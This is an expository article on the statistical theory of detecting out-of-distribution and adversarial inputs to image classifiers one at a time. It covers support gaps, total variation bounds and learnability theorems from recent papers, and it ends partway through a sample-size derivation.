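# Support gaps between normal and abnormal data, and the limits of detecting adversarial inputs one at a time

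## What a single-input detector has to decide

A single-input detector examines one input to a machine-learning model and labels it clean or not clean. Engineers add such detectors to image classifiers, driving systems and medical software because models in use receive inputs unlike their training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user uploading a selfie to a food classifier. The classifier has no category for faces, so without a detector it labels the selfie as a dish. With a detector, the system can refuse to answer or pass the picture to a person.

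Deep neural networks tend to do well on data that resemble their training data and worse on other data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-based aircraft landing, explains that this is the usual reason for using detectors. The paper also says that safety authorities such as EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, have stressed the need for this kind of monitoring. But how well a detector can work depends a good deal on where the abnormal inputs come from.

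### Distributions and supports

Statisticians describe the kind of data the model learned from as a distribution, which assigns a probability to each region of the space of possible inputs. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Most points in that space look like television static. Photographs of cats and lorries occupy a very small part of it, and a distribution of such photographs assigns its probability to that part.

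The support of a distribution is the smallest closed region that contains all of its probability ("closed" means that the region includes its own edge). If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the support is the interval from 0 to 1. The support shows where inputs can fall but not how often, so a region that clean data reach once in a billion draws still belongs to it.

Clean data, also called in-distribution data, are inputs from the distribution that the system learned from and should handle. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from any other distribution. The two distributions overlap if both have positive probability density throughout some region. They have a gap between them if their supports are a positive distance apart. Two distributions can have neither an overlap nor a gap. For example, if one is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, their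 supports share only the point 1, which has probability zero under both, and the distance between the supports is zero.

Nobody can write down the clean distribution for real data. Developers have a finite sample from it, and where the clean region ends is partly a matter of judgement. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* with CIFAR-10 pictures brightened in steps. Their classifier got 93.7% of the originals right, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. They find no simple answer to when the pictures stop being clean. Researchers usually settle the matter by convention, counting the test pictures that came with the training data as clean and some other collection as out-of-distribution (OOD).

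### The detector and its two kinds of error

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) define a detector as a function *h* from the space of inputs to the set {0, 1}, where 1 means clean and 0 means not clean. Its output depends only on the current input, so earlier inputs have no effect and the same input always gets the same output.

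Such a function can go wrong by flagging a clean input, which is a false alarm, or by letting an abnormal input through, which is a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. Detection power is the share of abnormal inputs that it flags, so the miss rate is one minus the power. If a fraction α of the incoming inputs is abnormal, the overall error rate is

(1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate.

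The overall error rate can be badly misleading when abnormal inputs are rare. Suppose that 100,000 inputs arrive, 100 of them abnormal, and that the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 90%. It catches 90 of the 100 abnormal inputs but also flags 4,995 clean ones, for an overall error rate of about 5%. A rule that never flags anything has an overall error rate of only 0.1%, even though it catches no abnormal inputs. The operator also seldom knows the share of abnormal inputs, α, in advance, and an opponent can change it at will. It is therefore better to report the false-alarm rate and the power separately.

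Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. An image classifier typically outputs a probability for each class, and a common, simple detector flags the picture if the largest of these is low. Whoever sets the threshold has to make a tradeoff, because a stricter one catches more abnormal inputs but also raises more false alarms. Researchers compare scores without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly drawn clean input scores as cleaner than a randomly drawn abnormal one, with ties counting half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

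Yang and colleagues, like many in the field, treat clean inputs as the "positives". The "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" in such papers is therefore the share of abnormal inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the clean ones. In the terms above, it is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

### Inputs that an opponent has changed

An adversarial input is a clean input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of distance. *One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, ICML 2025; *DDAD* for short), a paper on defending image classifiers, describes the attacker as replacing a clean input *x* with *x* + δ, where the size of δ is at most ε and the true label does not change.

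They use a budget of 8/255 per colour value for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means up to eight steps up or down, about 3% of the full range. A pixel with a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128, and a person would most likely not notice the change. But the attacker can shift all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once and pick the direction for each. A standard method works out whether raising or lowering each value increases the model's error, moves it a little that way, and repeats until the budget runs out or the model gives the wrong answer.

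*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of an aeroplane that reaches a classifier for cats and dogs. Nobody chose the aeroplane to beat a detector. To a person, it looks nothing like a cat or a dog, and the classifier has no right answer to give. A doctored cat picture, by contrast, has a right answer that the model misses, and the budget limits how far it can be from a clean picture.

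In the set-up of Zhang and colleagues, the clean distribution is fixed, and the attacker looks through a set of possible adversarial distributions for the one that does the most damage. Unlike ordinary abnormal data, an attacker who knows about the detector can adapt to it by looking for a distribution that also evades detection, which is called an adaptive attack.

The field's terminology blurs this difference. Yang and colleagues divide changes of distribution into semantic shift, where new classes appear, and covariate shift, where the inputs change but the set of labels does not. They list adversarial examples under covariate shift, alongside changes of style. This fits the broad definition of OOD given above, since doctored pictures come from a different distribution. However, most research on OOD detection tests detectors on semantic shift, such as spotting aeroplanes when the normal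 data are cats and dogs. Good results on these tests are weak evidence that a detector can catch attacks.

### Four questions that look alike

People use detectors to answer at least four questions, often under the same name: whether an input is OOD, whether it is adversarial, whether the model will get it wrong, and whether a group of inputs, taken together, differs from clean data. In practice, the answers do not always agree.

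The most studied confusion is between being OOD and being misclassified. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which collection each picture came from, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would stop. They tried 27 OOD collections with two networks each. In the 18 runs with new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, so in at least half of those runs the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them mistakes on clean pictures. The shortfall was larger with covariate shifts and adversarial attacks. The detector also rejected correct answers, since the classifier was still right about many of the altered pictures. Errors can occur even on training data, the clearest example of clean data, and one of their networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 pictures it had learned from.

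Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make the same complaint about how researchers score detectors. Their example is a classifier that tells apes from bears. Its inputs include an ape of a breed missing from the training data, a meerkat and a house number. Any answer is an error for the meerkat and the house number, but the classifier may well label the unfamiliar ape correctly, and then it is unclear why a detector should flag it. When Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors by the errors they caught across many kinds of shift, the simple largest-probability score performed best overall, ahead of several more elaborate methods. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) still describes joint evaluation of misclassification and outlier detection as under-explored.

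Li and colleagues go further and argue that popular OOD detectors measure something other than whether an input came from a different distribution. Some measure how unsure the model is about the label, and others measure how far the model's internal features for the input lie from those of the training data. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and lorries and then showed it dogs. A standard feature-distance detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because nothing in the training had required the network to tell dogs from cats. They picked those classes to expose the weakness, so the result does not indicate average performance. It does show that a low AUROC can reflect a poor choice of features, even if pictures of dogs and cats are easy to separate.

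Guérin and colleagues distinguish adversarial inputs from ordinary covariate shift by malicious intent. That is a fair description, but a detector has only the pixel values, which contain no separate sign of intent. Fog on a lens can also make a classifier fail. An operator may want to clean a foggy lens but block an attacker's account, and a detector that reports only "not clean" does not help with that decision.

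A batch test checks whether a group of inputs follows the clean distribution, and it can detect shifts that a single-input rule would miss. Suppose the brightness of clean pictures averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a worn sensor moves the average to 0.52. One picture with a brightness of 0.52 is ordinary. But the average of 1,000 clean pictures has a standard deviation of only about 0.003, so a shift of 0.02 in that average is easy to detect.

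A statistical test on a group of inputs gives a verdict only on the group as a whole. It can reveal that an attack is going on but cannot identify the inputs that the attacker changed, as *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) pointed out early on. A difference between distributions also doesn't have to mean an attack. *USAD* (2026), which presents a recent batch test for adversarial inputs, acknowledges that harmless shifts may trigger it too, although in the one such shift it examines, the harmless and adversarial batches remained easy to tell apart. Safety engineers generally need verdicts on both single inputs and groups. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for monitoring that catches individual OOD inputs as well as shifts in the data as a whole.

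### The claim about gaps

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for testing inputs in batches. First, a batch test lets them cap the false-alarm rate, which they set at 5%. Second, they write that for a single-input detector to work perfectly, "there must be a gap in the support set" between clean and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. They credit the proof to Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They say the theory also applies to adversarial problems, where no such gap exists, and conclude that this makes "perfect instance-wise detection generally difficult".

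The passage literally says that the "support set" does not exist in adversarial settings, but it must mean the gap. It also does not derive the step from OOD data to attacks. It concludes only that perfect detection is difficult in general, so a detector that misses one attack in a hundred does not contradict it.

The theorems are more exact than the summary, even though Feng Liu is an author of both papers. Fang and colleagues deal with overlap, and ask whether an algorithm that receives only clean samples can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the samples accumulate. They discuss a minimum distance between the supports as a favourable case, but do not prove that every perfect detector needs one. The two uniform distributions that meet at 1, for example, have no gap between them, yet a cut at 1 separates them without error. The existence of an error-free rule does not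 mean that it can be learned from clean data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a longer version that keeps the same definitions and also covers AUROC.

The claim needs to be examined in steps before anyone relies on it. Someone building or judging a detector would first state the exact condition for error-free detection, and what more it takes to learn such a detector from clean data. They would then check whether the condition plausibly holds for the real inputs at hand. The next step is to work out how much of any gap between normal and abnormal data survives an attacker who can change inputs in any direction within a budget. If little survives, error-free detection is out of reach, and they would have to find out which error rates are still achievable and whether a single-input detector, a batch test or some mixture suits the system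 better. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from image classifiers, and coverage is uneven even within computer vision. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* counts very few OOD detectors for systems that have to locate objects in a picture as well as name them.

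## When error-free detection is possible

Suppose first that the detector's designer knows the clean distribution *P* and the OOD distribution *Q* exactly. Nothing needs to be learned from data, so any remaining errors come from the distributions themselves. A limit found this way applies to every single-input detector, regardless of its architecture or amount of training data.

### The smallest possible error

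A detector without randomness comes down to a set *A* of inputs that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is *P*(*A*), the probability that a clean input falls in *A*, and its power is *Q*(*A*). If clean and OOD inputs are equally common, the overall error rate is

½ × *P*(*A*) + ½ × (1 − *Q*(*A*)) = ½ × [1 − (*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*))].

Only the difference *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) depends on the choice of *A*. The largest value it can take is the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for perfectly separable ones. Hence

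smallest error at equal shares = (1 − TV) / 2.

The formula is standard in statistics and is used well beyond OOD detection. For example, *Decentralized Detection with Robust Information Privacy Protection* (2018) uses it to measure how well an observer can guess a hidden state.

The best *A* depends on the density *p* of clean data and the density *q* of OOD data. Adding a small region to *A* raises the power in proportion to *q* there and the false-alarm rate in proportion to *p*, so the best *A* contains only the points where *q* is larger than *p*. At each point, this rule still misclassifies inputs from the less likely source. The integral of the smaller density over the whole space is 1 − TV, and the error is half of that.

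In a simple example, each input is a single number. Clean inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and OOD inputs over [0.8, 1.8]. An input of 0.5 must be clean and an input of 1.3 must be OOD, but 0.9 could equally well be either. The interval from 0.8 to 1 holds 20% of each distribution, so TV is 0.8, and the lowest possible error rate is 0.1 when clean and OOD inputs are equally common. More computing power can't reduce this error, because an input of 0.9 contains no further information about which distribution it came from.

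### A ceiling on power

Clean and OOD inputs are seldom equally common, but TV also gives a limit that does not depend on their shares. Since *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) is never larger than TV, a detector with false-alarm rate *a* has

power ≤ *a* + TV,

and of course never more than 1. A detector that tosses a coin for some inputs cannot beat this either, because its rates are averages of the rates of detectors that don't. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) takes the same bound from the literature on hypothesis testing and applies it to an attacker who tries to tell two distributions apart. In a plot of power against false-alarm rate, the ceiling is a straight line that starts at TV on the vertical axis and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1.

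This can be used to check whether a specification is achievable. For example, 99% power at a 1% false-alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.98 between the normal and abnormal distributions. If the distributions are closer than that, no single-input detector can meet the specification.

Even the best detector does not always reach the ceiling. It does in the example with the two intervals, where flagging everything above 1 gives no false alarms and 80% power, and flagging everything above 0.95 gives 5% false alarms and 85% power. But for two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means one unit apart, the TV is about 0.38, so the ceiling at a 5% false-alarm rate is 43%, while the best detector has a power of only about 26%.

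The area under the ceiling limits the AUROC as well:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses this expression for the AUROC of the best possible detector of machine-written text, though for many pairs of distributions it is only an upper limit. For the two intervals, it gives the exact value, 0.98. Yet a fifth of the OOD inputs fall where clean inputs are just as dense, so a high AUROC is poor evidence that two distributions are separable.

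### What zero error requires of the supports

By the first formula, the error can be zero only if TV is 1. The equal shares make no difference here. As long as both kinds of input occur at all, zero error means a false-alarm rate of 0 and a power of 1, and a set *A* with those two properties exists exactly when TV is 1. ("Zero error" means that mistakes have probability zero. A rule may still be wrong about an input that practically never arrives.)

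If the supports have no point in common, TV is 1, and a detector that flags everything outside the clean support catches every OOD input and no clean ones. TV can also be 1 when the supports share a point, as in the earlier example of two uniform distributions that meet at 1.

Two distributions can even have the same support and still be perfectly separable. Let the clean distribution be uniform on [0, 1]. For the OOD distribution, list the fractions between 0 and 1 and give the first a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Every number in [0, 1] has fractions arbitrarily close to it, so the smallest closed set containing all the fractions is the whole interval, and both distributions have support [0, 1]. A uniform draw has probability zero of being a fraction, so a rule that flags fractions and accepts everything else makes no errors, and TV is 1.

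A computer could not run that rule, because it stores every number as a fraction. But the example shows that closed supports do not quite determine whether error-free detection is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri write that learning with no risk is impossible in general when the supports overlap. That is right if "overlap" means that both distributions put probability on the same region, but shared support alone does not force any error.

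Fang and colleagues avoid the problem by defining overlap through densities. They choose a common measure of size for sets of inputs, such as length for continuous data or a count of points for discrete data, and write both distributions as densities with respect to it. The distributions overlap if the set where both densities are positive has positive size. Since 1 − TV is the integral of the smaller density, which is positive only on that set, the distributions overlap exactly when TV is below 1. Two distributions that put all their probability on the same point therefore overlap, while the distribution on the fractions and the uniform distribution do not.

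These distinctions mostly don't matter for digital images. Image files store colour values as whole numbers, so there are finitely many possible pictures of any given size. The support is the set of pictures with positive probability, and error-free detection is possible exactly when no picture has positive probability under both distributions. Two different pictures differ by at least one level in at least one colour value, so separable distributions of stored images always have a gap between them. In this narrow sense, the claim that perfect detection needs a gap is true for image files. But the gap may be a single level, 1/255, which is far smaller than the 8/255 by which attackers are usually allowed to change each colour value.

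### An unknown OOD distribution and an unknown share

In practice the builder has only clean samples. The OOD distribution is unknown, and so is α, the share of OOD inputs in the incoming stream. The two intervals already show what goes wrong. The only real decision is what to do with inputs between 0.8 and 1, and the right choice depends on α:

| OOD share α | Error if the overlap counts as clean | Error if the overlap counts as OOD |
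|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

With an OOD share of 0.1, accepting inputs in the overlap lets through 20% of the OOD inputs, for an error of 0.02, while flagging them stops 20% of the clean inputs, for an error of 0.18. With a share of 0.9, accepting them gives an error of 0.18 and flagging them gives 0.02.

In every row, the training data are numbers drawn uniformly from [0, 1], so a learning algorithm cannot use them to distinguish the rows. If it flags a fraction *s* of the overlap, its error exceeds the minimum by 0.16 × *s* when α is 0.1 and by 0.16 × (1 − *s*) when α is 0.9. These two excesses add up to 0.16, so at least one of them is 0.08 or more, however many clean samples the algorithm trains on.

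Fang and colleagues turn this into a general theory. An algorithm receives *n* clean samples and returns a detector from some class *H*, such as all those a given neural network can represent. They call OOD detection learnable if the algorithm's expected error converges to the best error in *H* as *n* grows, at one common rate for every pair of distributions considered. They mostly study sets of problems in which each pair can occur with any share α from 0 up to (but not including) 1. On such a set, an algorithm succeeds only if its detectors do well at all shares at once.

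From this they derive a test that they call the linear condition. For every allowed pair and every α,

least overall error = (1 − α) × least false-alarm rate + α × least miss rate.

The clean data may have several classes, in which case the first term on the right also counts confusions between them. With one class, that term is the false-alarm rate. The left side uses one detector for both kinds of input, while the right side allows a separate detector for each. The left side is therefore never smaller than the right, and the two are equal only if some detector in *H*, or a sequence of them, comes arbitrarily close to both minimum rates at once.

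The right side of the linear condition is often zero simply because *H* contains a detector that accepts everything, which has no false alarms, and one that flags everything, which has no misses. The condition then requires the least overall error to be zero at every α. For the two intervals, the least overall error is 0.2 times the smaller of α and 1 − α, which reaches 0.1 at α = 0.5, so the condition fails.

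By their Theorem 2, when the pair of distributions is fixed and every share is possible, detection is learnable if and only if the linear condition holds. The "if" half is weaker than it seems, because with only one possible pair, the algorithm in the proof can ignore its samples. Given *n* samples, it returns the *n*th detector from a prepared list of ever better ones. "Learnable" here means only that one answer works for every share. With more possible pairs, the condition is still necessary but may not be sufficient.

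Lemma 1 shows that the linear condition fails and detection is not learnable if some allowed pair overlaps and detectors in *H* can push the false-alarm rate to zero if misses are ignored, and the miss rate to zero if false alarms are ignored. To prove it, Fang and colleagues find a part of the overlap, of positive size, on which both densities stay above some fixed positive number. Any detector has to give each input there a single label, and either label is wrong for a definite share of the arrivals. So the least overall error is positive for every α strictly between 0 and 1, although the right side of the condition is zero.

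Theorem 4 shows that if every pair of distributions is possible, OOD detection is not learnable for any class *H* in which one detector accepts an input that another flags. The proof puts all the probability of both distributions on that input, so clean and OOD data are identical and TV is 0.

That is an extreme case, since practical detectors aren't built to tell identical inputs apart. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every conceivable problem, but it implies little about any particular one. Lemma 1 is more worrying for a practitioner because an overlap of any size is enough for it to apply. Theorem 18 in the same paper applies the lemma to detectors built from standard neural networks, including those that threshold the largest class probability. With a single clean class, one overlapping pair among the allowed problems makes detection unlearnable for all of them. If the clean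 data have several classes that overlap each other, the classifier makes some errors even on clean data, and Lemma 1 no longer applies. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection may then be learnable in some special cases despite overlap between clean and abnormal data.

They also suspect that overlap occurs in common tests, such as the one with CIFAR-10 as clean data and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, as OOD data. They write only that some tasks of this kind "may imply the overlap condition", and leave open when detection on them is feasible.

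### How much the theorems forbid

In these results, "not learnable" means that no algorithm can approach the best overall error on all the allowed problems at a common rate. A detector can still be useful in this setting. In the interval example, a detector that flags everything above 1 has no false alarms and 80% power at every share α. That may satisfy an operator who sets a false-alarm limit and accepts the power that comes with it. The impossibility appears when the same detector also has to minimise the overall error for an unknown α.

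Garov and Chaudhuri treat α as known in their definitions, and remark that detection can then be learnable even for some pairs with overlapping supports. If OOD inputs are rare, say α = 0.1, flagging an input lowers the overall error only where the OOD density is more than nine times the clean density. If the OOD data are too spread out to reach that level anywhere inside the clean region, the best rule is to accept the whole region, and the builder doesn't need to know where in it the OOD inputs fall.

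Disjoint supports remove the obstacle that overlap creates, but they do not by themselves make detection learnable from clean data.

### The same problem with rankings

The AUROC does not depend on the unknown share α, but Fang and colleagues show that a similar difficulty arises because the OOD distribution is also unknown. Their second linear condition concerns two OOD distributions paired with the same clean distribution. If detection is learnable under the AUROC, the best AUROC against a mixture of the two must equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each, using the mixture's weights.

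Adding a second possible OOD distribution to the interval example breaks this condition. The clean data remain on [0, 1], but the OOD data can now come from either [0.8, 1.8] or [−0.8, 0.2], and clean samples don't reveal which. Against either interval alone, the best AUROC is 0.98. For the upper interval, the best score ranks clean inputs between 0.8 and 1 below all other clean inputs. For the lower interval, it does the same to those between 0 and 0.2. No single ranking can do both, because each end would have to rank below the other. The best AUROC against an even mixture of the two intervals is therefore 0.96, whereas the condition requires 0.98.

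Their Theorem 6 is the counterpart of Theorem 4. If the available scores include two that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders, no algorithm can learn to reach the best AUROC for all distributions.

### No free lunch, and a definition that leaves out the OOD data

Without any assumption about the OOD data, no method can guarantee better results than random chance, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) gives a short version of the argument under its usual name, "no free lunch". For a given clean distribution and detector, the error at equal shares is ½ × [1 + *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)], where *A* is again the set the detector flags. With no assumption to rule it out, the OOD distribution can be one that puts no more probability on *A* than the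 clean distribution does. The error is then at least ½, the same as for a coin toss.

The TV formula applies to the best detector for two fixed distributions, while the no-free-lunch argument concerns the worst OOD distribution for a fixed detector. Some other detector may easily detect inputs from that distribution. Suppose that clean data are uniform on [0, 1], the detector flags everything outside that interval, and every OOD input is exactly 0.5. The detector misses all the OOD inputs. But TV is 1, and a rule that flags only the value 0.5 would make no errors, although the builder had no reason to choose that rule beforehand.

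This example also suggests a way out. A detector that accepts exactly the clean support can fail only on OOD inputs that fall inside the support. Seleznova and colleagues propose to stop counting those as OOD. An input is OOD, by their definition, if it lies outside the clean support, and the ideal detector flags exactly those inputs. (For them the support is the set where the clean density is positive, which can differ slightly from the closed region used elsewhere.)

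Their main reason is that whether a fixed input counts as clean or OOD should not depend on what the other distribution is. Under the likelihood rule, it does depend on this for an input of 0.9 in the interval example, although the model's prediction for 0.9 is the same either way. They take the clean distribution to cover the inputs the model can classify correctly, so anything outside it is beyond the model's competence.

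The definition makes the problem well-posed, but a detector that follows it accepts the OOD draws between 0.8 and 1 by design, even though they come from another source. The relabelling therefore doesn't help an operator who cares about the source. The definition is also only loosely linked to competence in real networks, which misclassify some clean pictures too, as Guérin and colleagues found. Finally, a support doesn't reflect how often inputs occur. If a sensor adds Gaussian noise, every reading has positive density, even if tiny, so the clean support is the whole space and the ideal detector never flags anything.

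The definition does allow a guarantee for individual inputs that requires no assumption about the OOD data. Seleznova and colleagues describe each input by a list of features and work out which directions in feature space the clean data occupy. If an input's features point partly outside those directions, and the features vary continuously around that input, it must lie outside the clean support. Suppose that all clean pictures are grey, so that red, green and blue are equal at every pixel. A picture with one reddish pixel is then certainly OOD. A grey picture may be OOD too, so passing the test doesn't show that an input is clean. Seleznova and colleagues also prove that the method detects nothing if the clean features occupy every available direction, as they would if the camera added independent noise to each colour. Their practical detector therefore measures how much of an input's feature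 vector lies within the main clean directions and flags the input if that share falls below a threshold.

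## Whether a detector can be learned from clean data alone

Suppose the clean and OOD supports have no point in common, so that an error-free rule exists. The builder must find that rule, or one nearly as good, from clean samples alone. The samples show where clean inputs have fallen so far, but not whether the empty space between two of them belongs to the clean region or contains OOD data. Collecting more samples shrinks these spaces but doesn't eliminate them.

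### Disjoint supports are not enough

Fang and colleagues prove a first negative result for detectors from a limited class. They measure the size of a class by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that detectors in the class can label in every possible way. For example, one class consists of detectors that each accept an interval of numbers and flag the rest. Given any two numbers, an interval can contain both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Given three numbers, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. In ordinary supervised learning, where the algorithm gets labelled examples of both normal and abnormal inputs, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension.

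Theorem 5 of Fang and colleagues shows that, for a class of detectors with finite VC dimension, detection is not learnable over the set of all pairs of normal and abnormal distributions with disjoint supports if two conditions hold. For every input, the class must contain a detector that flags it, and there must be no upper limit on how many inputs a detector in the class can accept. Both conditions are mild, and detectors that threshold a network's score usually meet them.

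Garov and Chaudhuri point out that this theorem relies on the class being too small. Disjoint supports can have boundaries of any complexity, and a class with finite VC dimension cannot reproduce all of them. Their Theorem 2 shows that a richer class would not help, since detection is still not learnable when the algorithm can return any set of inputs as its detector and the OOD share α is known.

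The theorem also shows that disjoint supports do not ensure even non-uniform learnability, which is a weaker requirement than uniform learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size, fixed in advance from the desired accuracy and confidence, is enough for every pair of distributions considered. It is non-uniformly learnable if an algorithm can draw clean samples until it meets a stopping rule, then return a detector with the same accuracy and confidence. The number of samples may differ from pair to pair, but the algorithm must eventually stop.

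The proof starts with clean inputs that are uniform on [0, 1] and OOD inputs that all equal 2. Any algorithm that is sure to stop will almost always do so within some number *M* of samples. An altered problem removes an interval of width *w* from [0, 1], moves its probability to the value 3, and puts all the OOD inputs at a single number *y* inside the removed interval. The supports are still disjoint. *M* samples from the original clean distribution all miss the interval with probability at least 1 − *Mw*, which is close to 1 if *w* is small enough. When they all miss it, the altered problem produces the same training data as the original, and the algorithm returns the same detector.

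Suppose that the algorithm's expected error is at most λ on every such problem. If it accepts *y* with probability *p*, its error on the altered problem is at least α*p*, so *p* is at most λ/α. The cut could be anywhere, so this limit applies to every number in the interval. On the original problem, the detector therefore accepts on average no more than a share λ/α of [0, 1], and it flags the rest, all of which is clean. Its error there is at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α). That error is at most λ by assumption, and rearranging gives

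λ ≥ α(1 − α).

When a tenth of the inputs are OOD, the lower bound on the error is 0.09. Accepting every input gives an error of 0.1, so the clean samples can hardly help.

In fact, they cannot help at all in the worst case, because the detector's false alarms count against it in the altered problem too. If it accepts a share *s* of the interval and *y* is a random point there, its expected error is about α*s* + (1 − α)(1 − *s*), which is never below the smaller of α and 1 − α. Accepting everything or flagging everything, whichever has the lower error, already achieves that.

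The same construction refutes a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Their Theorem 5 considers all disjoint pairs, more than any class of finite VC dimension could separate, so it seemed possible that detection would become learnable if the problems were limited to those the class can solve. They conjectured that detection is learnable if the class is learnable in ordinary supervised learning and every allowed pair meets the linear condition. In the counterexample, each detector accepts the value 3 and all of [0, 1] except one number. (The formula that Garov and Chaudhuri give for the class omits the 3, which it needs.) No detector in this class flags two numbers in the interval, so its VC dimension is 1. For every problem in the proof, the class contains an error-free detector, the one that leaves out *y*, but a learner can't tell from the clean samples which detector that is.

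All of this concerns the worst case, in which someone may choose the distributions after studying the algorithm. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks are better behaved. The next question is which properties of the data are enough for a detector to succeed.

### What a known minimum distance adds

Every pair of distributions in the proof has a gap. In the altered problem, *y* can be as far as *w*/2 from the nearest clean input, which is small but positive. Disjoint bounded supports always have a gap, because two disjoint closed sets are a positive distance apart if at least one of them is bounded. (Two unbounded sets can be disjoint and still have no gap. The whole numbers from 2 upwards share no member with 2 + 1/2, 3 + 1/3, 4 + 1/4 and so on, but the distance between the two sets is zero.) So for bounded data, assuming a gap adds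 nothing to assuming disjoint supports, and the builder still has no lower limit on the gap's size.

Suppose the builder does know that the supports are more than some distance τ (tau) apart. Garov and Chaudhuri then use a simple learner that accepts an input if it lies within τ of at least one training sample and flags it otherwise. The accepted region is a union of balls of radius τ, one around each sample.

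This detector never accepts an OOD input, because every training sample lies in the clean support and every OOD input is more than τ from every point of that support. This holds for any number of training samples, any OOD distribution and any share α. The only errors are false alarms on clean inputs farther than τ from every sample. Each new sample can only enlarge the accepted region, so the false-alarm rate never rises. The detector doesn't protect against an attacker, who can alter a training picture slightly and keep it within τ of the original.

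It falls to zero because a bounded region that holds nearly all the clean probability can be divided into finitely many cells no more than τ across. The detector accepts a whole cell once the cell contains one sample, and every cell with positive probability eventually contains one. Detection is therefore non-uniformly learnable when τ is known, which is Theorem 3 of Garov and Chaudhuri.

The learner also needs a rule for when to stop. It can first estimate how far the clean data extend by drawing samples and measuring the distance from the first one to the farthest. About 740 samples are enough for the ball with that radius around the first sample to hold 99.5% of the clean probability, with 97.5% confidence. The learner then works inside that ball, and the number of further samples it needs depends on the ball's size.

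According to their Theorem 4, no single sample size works for all distributions if the data can spread without limit. A counterexample uses 3*n* points on a line, spaced 2τ apart. The clean distribution is uniform on 2*n* of them, chosen at random, and the OOD distribution is uniform on the other *n*. After *n* clean samples, at least *n* clean points remain unseen, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the OOD points. A detector that accepts all the unseen points misses every OOD input, for an error of α. One that flags them all gives a false alarm on at least half of the clean inputs, for an error of at least (1 − α)/2. No mixture of the two does better on average than the smaller of these errors. Because the line can be as long as needed, the counterexample works for every *n*.

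If the builder also knows a maximum diameter for the clean support, the number of cells has a limit, and so does the number of samples needed. Detection is therefore uniformly learnable (their Theorem 5). Fang and colleagues had already proved uniform learnability with a gap of known size when the whole input space is closed and bounded. They add that a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures how far an input lies from the closest training samples, approaches the best possible error in that setting. The union of balls is such a detector, with one neighbour and a threshold of τ.

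A builder who doesn't know τ could shrink the radius as the samples accumulate, slowly enough that the balls still cover the clean data. For any fixed pair of bounded, disjoint supports, the radius eventually falls below the distance between them, and the error tends to zero. This does not contradict Theorem 2, because the builder can never tell whether the radius is small enough yet. A detector built from the same training set could be nearly perfect on one OOD distribution and useless on another.

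### How many samples the distance condition needs

The cell argument gives a definite sample size. Suppose that *N* cells, none more than τ across, cover the clean data. A cell with clean probability *p* is still empty after *n* samples with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so its expected contribution to the false-alarm rate is at most *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is never more than 1/(e*n*), where e is about 2.718, and it comes close to that value when *p* is near 1/*n*. Likelier cells soon receive a sample, and much rarer ones hardly matter. Adding up the cells gives

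expected false-alarm rate ≤ *N* / (e*n*).

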